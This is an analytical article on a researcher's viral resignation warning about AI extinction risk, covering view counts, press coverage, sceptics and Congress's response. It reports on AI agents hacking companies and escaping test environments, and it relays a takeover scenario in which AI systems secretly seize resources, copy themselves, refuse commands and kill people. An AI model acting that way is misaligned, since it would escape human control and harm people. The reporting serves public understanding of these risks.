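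This was a surprising thing for a serving manager to write about his own employer. It did not fully confirm the thread, though many people treated it as if it did. Coxon's date was the end of the decade, about 2030, whereas Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. They also disagreed about Anthropic, which Coxon thought was irresponsible and Hubinger thought was doing its best at something nobody knew how to do.

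Samuel Marks came closer to Coxon's date. Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to check the work of AI systems more capable than they are. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios. That remark matters for Coxon's claim about executives, because it is a second person's report that the fear is strongest at the top. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg reports. (paddo credits Marks with that phrase as well, which appears to be a slip.)

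Support came from OpenAI too. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that scientists at both companies backed the warning. According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted, in a personal capacity, that they also thought the labs should slow down, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment "calls for extreme caution". Pachocki had published similar worries two days before the thread, so Coxon can't have prompted them. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. He wrote that day that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would probably mean losing control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happened, Axios reports.

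This agreement supports Coxon's third post, which is a claim about what people at the labs believe, since they are the right witnesses for that. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, and people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that work. Their agreement also doesn't show that the belief is true. The Next Web stresses that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that a subjective probability for something unprecedented isn't a measurement. Lambert is harsher, writing that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their sense of where the technology is going. He also admits that many of them bet on AI earlier than anyone else and have been right again and again.

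Outside the industry, many people saw Hubinger's reply either as a public-relations blunder or as a calculated attempt to sell Anthropic by making its product sound terrifying, weeks before it offered shares to the public. Axios reports both readings and accepts neither, because influential people in AI had been saying the same thing for years. The marketing theory also fits poorly with the rest of the reply, in which Hubinger said the company had no plan for controlling the technology. Investors might take the danger as a sign that the technology is powerful, but the lack of a plan would probably deter them.

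paddo thinks these replies are the whole reason the thread travelled so far. After earlier resignations there had been "silence from the building", as he puts it, and this time the building answered and agreed. He exaggerates the silence, since Sam Altman had replied publicly to Jan Leike in 2024. But it's true that nobody in Hubinger's position had endorsed one of those earlier warnings and attached a number to it. Forlini also thinks that Hubinger's quick agreement made the thread seem more serious.

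The timing fits this theory, because most of the views came after Hubinger wrote. It fits equally well with the reverse, that Hubinger had a large audience because the thread was already spreading. Without a count from the first hour and a half, there's no way to tell how much of the growth he caused. We can safely conclude that he changed what people were sharing, which by the next morning was the resignation together with a percentage from somebody who hadn't resigned.

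### How quickly the count grew

Reporters and bloggers quoted X's view counter as they wrote, so their figures give a rough curve of the thread's views. The earliest figure appeared on the morning of 9 September in Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) gave another a few hours later.

| When | Views of the opening post | Who quoted the figure |
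|---|---|---|
| 8 September, 5:04 pm Pacific | Coxon posts the thread | Geudens, from the post's time stamp |
| 9 September, morning | 86 million | Harding |
| 9 September, by about 12:45 pm Pacific | 104 million | Hopkins |
| 9 September | Over 110 million | Axios |
| 9 September | Over 115 million | Axios, interviewing Coxon |
| 10 September, about 1:30 pm Pacific | Over 150 million | Forlini |
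| 12 September | 167 million | Geudens |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |

PBS News Hour, the American public television programme, told viewers on 9 September that people had seen the post "more than 70 million times", although the count was already higher that morning. Most likely the programme's staff wrote the script early and didn't update it.

The post got over 60% of its views in the first 20 hours and nearly 90% in the first 45. It averaged more than 5 million views an hour until Hopkins's count, a little under 2 million an hour over the next day, and about 400,000 an hour for the two days after that. Between 12 and 13 September it gained only about 2 million. Anything that happened from 11 September onwards, including most of Coxon's later interviews, can therefore have added very little to the widely quoted total.

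### What X counts as a view

X counts each appearance of a post, so someone who scrolls past it on a phone in the morning and on a laptop in the afternoon adds two views to the total. Converting that total into a number of people requires knowing how many times the average person came across the post.

Even careful outlets misread the view count. Fortune described the thread as "seen by 100 million people". Lichtenberg wrote of over 100 million accounts on X telling us that talk of an AI apocalypse had become acceptable, but users don't express an opinion just by being shown a post.

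The copy of the post that Geudens reproduced shows 783,000 likes at 167 million views. An account can like a post only once, so at least 783,000 accounts saw it, though some may have been automated. The number of people who saw it is somewhere between 783,000 and 167 million, and headlines reported only the higher figure.

The count also covers only the opening post. Coxon put his claim that AI "could kill us all" in the third post, which people who scrolled past the first might never have seen, but Axios attributed the 115 million views to that sentence. Many people saw the sentence in headlines and on television, which X's counter doesn't measure.

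Likes and reposts are some guide to how people reacted. Using the figures that Geudens reproduced:

- likes: 783,000 ÷ 167 million ≈ 0.47% of views, or about one for every 213
- reposts: 162,000 ÷ 167 million ≈ 0.10%, or about one for every 1,030
- replies: 19,600 ÷ 167 million ≈ 0.01%, or about one for every 8,500

A day later paddo found 790,000 likes at 169 million views, again about 0.47%. People can see a post several times but like it only once, and most people scroll past most posts without pressing anything, so this percentage doesn't show how many viewers agreed or disagreed.

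A letter by Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic in February, drew about 5,000 reposts from roughly 1 million views. That rate of 0.5% is about five times the rate for Coxon's thread. A gap like this would be expected if Sharma's letter mostly reached people who already cared about AI safety and Coxon's thread reached many who didn't. The comparison is rough, because the rates come from different stages of each post's life and the Sharma figures are round numbers. Either way, Coxon's reach didn't come from an unusually high share of readers reposting the thread.

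A count above 100 million is also less exceptional than it sounds. In November 2024 Ally Louks, a researcher at Cambridge, posted a photograph of herself with her thesis to announce that she had passed her PhD. According to Times Higher Education's *Academic Twitter is dead, says Cambridge PhD trolled over thesis* (2024), the post had more than 116 million views within ten days and drew a great deal of abuse. Those views don't show that 116 million people were interested in her research or approved of it. Coxon's post grew faster and reached a higher count, but its views don't measure interest or approval either, and some of those who shared it were mocking him.

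The thread spread well beyond X and the people who usually discuss AI there. Forlini reports that the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini also says that a warning of this kind turned up for the first time in her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology. One of them wanted to know what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". This is only an anecdote, but it is better evidence that the thread reached ordinary people than another 10 million views would be.

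### Was it a coordinated campaign?

Coxon arranged some publicity. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. According to paddo, sceptics worked out that the Journal published its story 18 minutes before the thread appeared and that three AI policy accounts quoted the thread within 15 minutes. Geudens, relying on The Washington Post, adds that Coxon acknowledged asking a group chat of about ten people to amplify the thread once it was up. One of them was the founder of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety.

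Critics took this as a sign that the whole thing was a campaign by AI safety groups, with Coxon as its face. Geudens makes a fairly restrained version of this case. He points out that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow of Newspeak House, a London college that trains technologists to work in politics and campaigning, and he thinks this undermines the picture of Coxon as a lone, apolitical engineer. He accepts that none of it disproves what Coxon wrote. The newsletter Obsolete, which is sympathetic to Coxon's warning, dismissed such charges as conspiracy theories, while paddo thought the arrangement with the Journal was an ordinary press embargo of the sort anyone leaving with a message would use.

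Lambert takes a position between these, describing the spread as "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He knew about the Journal exclusive, but he only suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups of his plan in advance, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word. He thought those messages might have reached some prominent politicians. Coxon has acknowledged asking people in a group chat for help, which supports part of this guess, but he asked after posting. Nothing he has acknowledged shows that a politician knew beforehand.

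Lambert's view is useful here because he has no stake in defending the message. He considers the probability of complete human extinction too low to be worth discussing, yet he thinks Coxon acted sincerely and that the personal attacks on him were scapegoating. The decisive fact for Lambert is that nobody, including Coxon, knew the thread would spread so widely. He doesn't document this, but it's hard to see how anyone could have known, since Sharma's letter had drawn much less attention.

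The known coordination can directly explain only a small share of the views. If each of the ten people in the group chat had a million followers, which is generous, and every follower saw the post once, that would produce 10 million views, or roughly 6% of the total. The rest had to come from strangers sharing the thread and from X showing it to people who followed none of those involved. The early push may still have mattered, because a post that nobody shares in its first hour usually gets few views, but plenty of other posts get a similar push and still don't spread.

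Politicians mostly posted too late to have caused the thread's early growth. Judging by its identification number, the post by Senator Bernie Sanders that Lambert links to went up at about 8:14 am Pacific time on 9 September, 15 hours after Coxon's. The thread already had tens of millions of views by then. Lambert thinks other politicians were probably taking up an issue that was already gaining attention, and the timing of Sanders's post is consistent with his having done the same.

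Another coincidence made the episode look planned. On the same day as the thread, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress and has warned about extinction for years. Rogan has one of the largest podcast audiences in the world, so some listeners would have read Coxon's posts with the subject already in mind. Lambert accepts that the combination "looks like a very well-executed, coordinated media campaign", but he offers no evidence that anyone coordinated the dates.

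Two weeks later, the technology outlet Pirate Wires made the most specific allegation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, copied the outlet's summary. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public-relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, to coincide with Coxon going public.

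If the first claim is true, Coxon was not fully open about who was helping him, which counts against him. If the second is true, at least one firm knew the date beforehand, and Lambert's guess about advance notice was more accurate than Coxon's account. Either claim would explain little of the post's reach. A publicist can get someone on television, but the post had passed 100 million views by the afternoon after he wrote it, when the interviews were only beginning.

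## How the world's news outlets covered the resignation, and what sceptics answered

The first news report about Coxon was a Wall Street Journal article, based on an interview he gave before he posted his thread and carried in Greece by To Vima. It is about a researcher who no longer wants to take part in a rush to build AI that improves itself, and it mentions the destruction of humanity once, as something he fears could follow. It doesn't contain his most famous sentence, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Once the thread appeared, other newsrooms could quote that line, which was shorter and more frightening than the Journal's account.

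### The first reports

The Next Web published its story about seven and a half hours after the opening post, in the middle of the night in California, and its summary already included Evan Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct. Axios reported on 9 September that three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans this decade. In an unusual note to readers, Axios called this "self-evidently scary stuff" and admitted that "these vague warnings are impossible to validate or appraise". It published them anyway because it thought Congress and federal agencies needed to know what the creators of AI expected. It added that ignoring insiders seemed reckless because they see models nobody else has seen. Axios was candid about the reporters' problem, but readers were left with little except the insiders' word.

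Nolan's Fortune article that morning contained more independent reporting than most. OpenAI had told journalists the day before that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. Readers could compare that with the pauses OpenAI had announced over the summer.

The Associated Press was more restrained. Huamani paraphrased the famous sentence about AI killing everyone, writing that some people in AI development believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. Coxon did not answer the agency's messages and neither company replied immediately, so the report relies mainly on the posts and earlier news.

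CNN's wire service came closest to getting a response from Anthropic. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman called Coxon "relatively junior" and pointed out that his concerns were not new. When they asked Anthropic for comment, the company directed them to a follow-up post in which Hubinger cited Anthropic's risk report for the view that present AI is unlikely to gain the sort of power Coxon feared. Few headlines included this important qualification.

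### Television, radio and TMZ

PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), broadcast on 9 September, featured Amrith Ramkumar, the Journal reporter who wrote the exclusive. He thought the warning had gained wide attention mainly because Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, and because it followed several incidents of AI systems hacking other companies. He also said that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic", and believed that no private company could do this safely while it had to compete.

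That day, Pfeiffer and Huo (2026) spent much of their NPR radio segment, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, on how AI could kill people and what governments might do to prevent it. They ended by telling listeners that Anthropic gives money to NPR.

Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN that evening. The celebrity news site TMZ had published a write-up by 6:28 pm Pacific time, about 25 hours after the thread. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he had at first planned only to quit, then decided that his resignation should do some good by spreading on social media. TMZ also captioned one clip "viral by accident". The two accounts are compatible if he wanted an audience but did not expect one this large.

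CBS News introduced the accusation in a short video, *Anthropic researcher raises alarm after quitting job*, and explained the technology in a 9 September piece, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Coxon gave the network an interview on 10 September. The same day, he spoke to NPR's Scott Detrow for *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026) and to the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly. In *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), Kelly's website billed her programme as his first long interview since the thread.

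There is no dated ABC item on Coxon to compare with the other outlets' coverage, though it would be surprising if ABC had ignored him. Its nearest dated item is Good Morning America's *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026), from 13 February, which is about Mrinank Sharma.

By 17 September, news outlets needed a new reason to interview Coxon. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and featured Coxon as a commentator.

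### The press outside the United States

A fair amount of the foreign coverage passed on American reporting. To Vima ran the Journal's article, and The Bhutanese reprinted TIME's interview. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* drew on a 9 September report by CTech, an Israeli technology site. In India, Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* focused on Coxon's decision to leave his work at 27.

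On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and he called it "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered "Wow. Oh my god", according to Ball's essay in the British magazine Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

### What the headlines led with

Political leaning did not predict how an outlet first presented the story. On the right, Harding's article for the Daily Wire led with extinction, as did Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. So did two left-wing outlets, Common Dreams in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* and the British site Novara Media in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms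 ‘gambling with our lives’* gave more weight to competition between companies.

Left-wing and right-wing coverage differed by 10 September, when some conservative outlets began to discuss Coxon's motives. The conservative site Townhall tagged Bolt's (2026) article, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, with Senator Bernie Sanders's name and "AI fearmongering". Kelly asked Coxon about a possible connection to Sanders's legislation. By then the technology press was treating Coxon as a public figure, as in The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

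| Date | Source | Wording of the headline or opening | Leads with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Wall Street Journal, in To Vima | "racing to build systems they won't be able to control" | The race |
| 9 September | The Next Web | "AI labs are gambling with our lives" | The race |
| 9 September | Axios | "AI could kill all humans" | Extinction |
| 9 September | Harding, Daily Wire | "AI Could 'Kill Us All'" | Extinction |
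| 9 September | Williamson, Novara Media | "Could Kill Us All Within a Decade" | Extinction |
| 9 September | Nolan, Fortune | "gambling with our lives" | The race |
| 9 September | Huamani, Associated Press | "the dangers of AI development" | Danger in general |
| 9 September | TMZ | "Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears" | Coxon |
| 10 September | Bolt, Townhall | "Just Got a Lot More Complicated" | Coxon |
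| 10 September | The Information | "What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw" | Coxon |
| 10 September | CBS interview | "smart enough to kill us" | Extinction |

The categories are a little rough. "Gambling with our lives" is an accusation about companies' behaviour, but a reader who sees only those words will also gather that people might die.

Several outlets made mistakes, and some of these changed the warning. Novara wrote "within a decade", which means by 2036, whereas Coxon had written "by the end of the decade". CNN's wire story put Hubinger's estimate at "under 10%" when he had written that it was above 10%. On PBS, Geoff Bennett attributed a figure of roughly 10% to Coxon, whose thread contains no number. TMZ presented what Coxon had said other people believe as his own belief, and added the condition "without regulation". Nolan misdated the thread to Monday and Fox Business to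 Sunday, but these errors did less harm. More seriously, the coverage often merged the different claims made by Coxon, his former colleagues and Hubinger into one.

### What Coxon added in interviews

Coxon gave a more specific timetable in the Journal than in the thread. He said colleagues now talked about "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that "by the end of next year" (2027) "things could be out of control already". He feared that once systems began improving themselves, they could become capable enough to refuse commands. The loss of control he described could come well before any deaths, if there were any.

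On CNN, Coxon told Cooper that current AI does not threaten civilisation, but that the speed of improvement frightens him. He was less careful in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, where he said that the way AI is developing "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. The comparison is easy to picture, but it suggests malicious killer robots, an image that most researchers who worry about alignment have been trying to get away from for years.

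Reporters explained how AI might cause human extinction more fully than Coxon did in the thread. Huo said on NPR that companies might automate AI research so quickly that safety work couldn't keep up. The resulting systems could develop goals of their own, secretly seize resources and then wipe people out because they were in the way. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told her that once AI systems had enough control over data centres, factories and weapons, humanity could not recover from losing control of them. Ramkumar described a similar sequence on PBS, with drone swarms or robots as possible means. Huo cautioned that "we're not there yet", and Ramkumar said that people who describe these scenarios don't necessarily think them likely. Neither segment offered evidence that each step would follow from the one before, so audiences had little basis for judging whether the fear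 was justified.

Coxon told the Journal that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. When Cooper suggested that the companies' calls for rules might be "lip service", Coxon replied that they were "begging to be regulated". Ramkumar told PBS that Coxon and those who agreed with him wanted the United States, China and other leading economies to coordinate a slowdown if AI became too powerful, but thought this was unlikely to happen.

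Coxon also complained to the Journal that this work was happening on the MacBooks of engineers in San Francisco "instead of a bunker in the desert", as in the Manhattan Project. The comparison is odd for someone who wants a slowdown, because the Manhattan Project was a race to build a weapon. He seems to have meant that work this dangerous should at least happen under conditions that reflect the danger, but he didn't say who should be in charge of it.

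WIRED had published its interview with Coxon by 10 September, when *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reported it under a headline about "crunch time for humanity". According to Gizmodo, when WIRED asked about his future, Coxon said he might write independent commentary on AI, or work for an auditor or an outside body that regulates the labs or makes them more transparent.

### What were people supposed to do?

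In her Fortune column, Forlini complained of Coxon's silence on this point and said that such a vague warning was more likely to produce anxiety than change. She quoted Taylor Lorenz, who went further and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". That is a serious worry, because legislators who want to respond to a scare but have no specific failure to fix may well regulate the wrong thing.

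The Journal had partly answered Forlini's question two days before the column appeared, when it reported Coxon's call for government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. But those are for governments and companies to arrange, and Forlini was asking on behalf of a friend who covers the arts for a local news outlet. Forlini also partly defended Coxon, suggesting that because he hadn't produced documents, other researchers with doubts might not feel obliged to prove wrongdoing before saying they were uncomfortable.

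### Doubts about what AI can do

The writer and computer scientist Newport thought the Anthropic researchers were describing something much narrower than "AI". In his account, an agent is an ordinary computer program that prompts a language model with its goal and situation, carries out the next step the model generates, and repeats. Millions of programmers use agents like this without trouble. The alarming ones, such as those behind the summer's hacks, have hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed and few limits on what they may do, and they run for days without supervision. Newport doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent, but he expects them to do a great deal of damage. His solution is to stop building them, which he thinks would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost none of their projected revenue.

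This proposal is more practical than anything in the thread, and people can support it whatever they think about extinction. I doubt it would have as few drawbacks as Newport suggests. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from agents that ran for days, so the ability to work that long with little help is valuable for research unrelated to hacking. The labs would also lose what they learn about misuse from their hacking tests. Newport doubts superintelligence because he thinks language models are "more jagged and limited" than OpenAI's press releases suggest. The Navier–Stokes result is evidence that they are less limited than he thinks, though they could still be jagged.

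Newport is also unfair to the researchers in one respect. He writes that they "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but no such declaration appears in the posts he quotes. Coxon had just resigned, and Nolan reports that Samuel Marks had said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry's finances, was angrier. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (Zitron, 2026), he called the warnings specious and complained that Coxon was only repeating what colleagues had told him. He noted that Coxon didn't want to dwell on the Hugging Face attack, the one tangible example, when WIRED pressed him on it. He also ridiculed Coxon's claim on CBS that an AI could make 10,000 copies of itself, since a large model's weights take up terabytes of memory.

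The complaint about hearsay was much weaker once Hubinger and Marks had spoken for themselves. Zitron has a better point about Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators had documented the attack in detail, so Coxon could have relied on their findings instead of *The Terminator*. The objection to the copies is partly right. A company with enough hardware can easily run thousands of copies of a model, as OpenAI had just done, but to copy itself elsewhere, a model would have to move those terabytes and find computers able to run it.

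Zitron also accused Coxon of ignoring harms that had already happened. He listed deaths that he blames on ChatGPT and pollution from the gas turbines that power a data centre, and concluded that Coxon doesn't really care about AI's actual harms. Nothing in the interviews supports that conclusion, and Coxon could warn about one danger without denying another. Still, news programmes have limited time, and it's reasonable to ask why they gave so much more of it that week to a speculative harm than to harms with identifiable victims.

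### Who set the terms of the debate?

In an essay published on 7 October, Ball criticised journalism more than he criticised Coxon. He found "little interrogation" of where the claims came from, and thought reporters had assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. In his view, the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and journalists have few resources for challenging it. On this view, arguing about whether the risk is 5% or 10% misses the problem, because the industry has already decided what the argument is about.

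Axios had reasoned much as Ball describes, writing that insiders' access to unreleased models made it reckless to dismiss them. With that access, insiders can learn what a model can do, but they learn much less about whether governments, rival companies or ordinary obstacles would stop it from killing everybody, and engineers have no special expertise in those subjects.

His claim that the industry imposed the story is weaker, and his own history counts against it. He traces the warnings to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to Stephen Hawking, and to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom is a philosopher and Hawking was a physicist, and none of the four was promoting a commercial AI model. Companies later adopted the idea and may have profited from it, but they didn't invent it, and the origin of a warning doesn't determine whether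 it is true.

### The charge that doom is good for business

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, had long argued that companies like Anthropic use frightening claims to promote their models and raise money. Ramkumar said on PBS that Sacks calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get rules written to suit themselves. Even burdensome rules may help the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and safety departments that small competitors can't.

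Ramkumar replied that Coxon had left and had nothing obvious to gain. Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares. This is a better defence of Coxon than of the industry, but the theory also has to explain why Anthropic answered CNN by pointing to a post that played down the danger from current models. That looks more like an attempt to calm people than to exploit a scare, though any company preparing a listing might do the same on its lawyers' advice. The type of regulation matters too. An established company might welcome a licensing system that its rivals couldn't afford, but a ban on improving models, which Coxon had raised as a possibility, would stop the work on which its valuation depends.

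Anthropic's record share sale in November shows that the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but nobody knows whether the company would have raised less without them.

### What readers could check

Most of the reports from 9 September contained little beyond the thread, the replies from colleagues and a retelling of the summer's hacks. Axios, NPR, PBS, CNN, TMZ, The Philadelphia Inquirer, Fox Business, the Daily Wire, Common Dreams and Novara all quoted all or part of the sentence about AI killing us all. Someone who read all ten might have mistaken the repetition of one sentence for mounting evidence.

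The most useful additions were those readers could trace to a source. TMZ posted a copy of the thread, so people could see what Coxon had written. Nolan cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and CNN directed readers to Anthropic's risk report. Lichtenberg compared the thread's view count with those of earlier resignations, which put its reach in context. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for the article and that an editor had verified its accuracy.

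Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than in public was the hardest to check. Axios came closest to corroborating it, reporting that dozens of people inside the companies, with whom it had talked for months, sounded "increasingly spooked", but it named none of them. Nolan pointed to share prospectuses as a possible test. American law requires a company to describe the risks to its business in a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, so Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to tell investors in writing how dangerous they thought their products might become.

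## What AI companies and governments did, September to December 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus in the last week of October. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that one thing to learn from it was how the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. By then politicians had been responding to Coxon for seven weeks, and Anthropic's chief executive had said he mostly agreed with him.

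Some of what AI companies and governments did that autumn was a direct reaction to the thread. Much of it had started over the summer, after the Hugging Face incident, and some would probably have happened anyway. The thread changed what people in Washington said about AI, but there is no sign that Congress had turned any of that talk into law by early December.

### First reactions in Congress and in Britain

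Several members of Congress responded explicitly to the thread or to replies to it. On 9 September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, shared the thread and told anyone still denying the risks of unregulated AI to read it. He wanted mandatory safeguards, a testing regime, and urgent talks with China before and during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Representative Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, shared Evan Hubinger's reply and wrote "This is an emergency". *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026) reproduces both posts.

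Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reported that the alarm had become bipartisan by that afternoon, and quoted Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first". "Bipartisan" is accurate but a little generous, since *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, mostly Democrats and only a handful of Republicans. One Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

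The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their own staff from learning the subject.

The best-known Republican reaction came from Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate committee that handles technology. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that he called the risk "scary as hell". According to ainauten, a site that publishes machine-written news summaries, he also said in a television interview that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it highly concerning. If the summary is accurate, Cruz's concern was directly linked to the thread.

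This was unexpected from Cruz, who had spent much of the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI and had lost the vote 99 to 1, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He still didn't oppose the industry, though. That same week he told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Nellis (2026), in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*, took this as an argument for letting the industry do whatever it wants. That seems too harsh, since Cruz was negotiating a federal safety bill at the time. His reasoning is closer to what Coxon had described at Anthropic, where people think the technology is dangerous and conclude that they should build it before somebody worse does.

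Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had taken his position well before Coxon resigned. On 10 August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their own safety pledges and demanding that they pause AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*. He announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development on 3 September, five days before the thread, so the thread did not prompt the bill. In his announcement he cited the Hugging Face attack. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

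On 9 September, Sanders invited all senators to a private briefing and cited Coxon's post in the letter. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). The briefing, held on 16 September, is one of the few actions in Congress, as opposed to statements, with a documented link to the thread. Sanders might well have held it without Coxon, because the investigation of the Hugging Face incident gave him a good enough reason.

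In August, 51 House Democrats had already signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped from test environments, and had called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Having dozens of worried members in September was therefore a smaller change than it looks, although the concern had shifted from particular incidents to human extinction.

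In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg counts both as part of the political response in roughly the first 48 hours. He doesn't name either politician, so it is hard to tell whether they already held these views. Neither call committed the British government to anything.

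### The bills in Congress

Senators had almost certainly been negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill before Coxon resigned. Less than 33 hours after he posted his thread, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week, and senators rarely get that far in a day and a half. The News International nevertheless credited the thread with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one piece of legislation, which it said years of hearings had not done. The three were Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the Republican majority leader, John Thune.

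A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. She still thought the bill was the most likely route to any action in 2026.

The draft would have imposed a "duty of care", requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a version in which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking such steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, and if companies decided this for themselves, the duty would constrain them very little. Negotiators were also discussing how the government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, with the company able to challenge the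 decision in federal court.

Rozen writes that alarm about AI grew after Coxon's resignation, but she does not claim that the resignation produced the bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, pointed out that the draft would also override state AI laws. Cruz had wanted something like this for a year. It was also the part of the draft most likely to lose the support of people who wanted strong rules.

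On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and other organisations sent the Senate a joint letter (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and told Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The letter cites the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". It doesn't name Coxon, but he was by far the best known of the people it could have meant.

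On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the senators had no bipartisan agreement, so any markup (the committee session to amend and vote on a bill) would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress. It was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election.

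Several other proposals were competing for attention.

| Proposal | What it would do | Before the thread | Stage reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until federal rules exist | Announced 3 September | Unveiled 23 September |
| Draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Duty of care, government testing, a way to block unsafe models | Talks almost certainly under way | Stalled, with no bill introduced |
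| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Existing bill | Sponsors asking leaders for a vote |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | A "kill switch" that a human can operate | Existing bill | Lieu promoting it |
| Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight of advanced models | Existing proposal | Sponsors promoting it |

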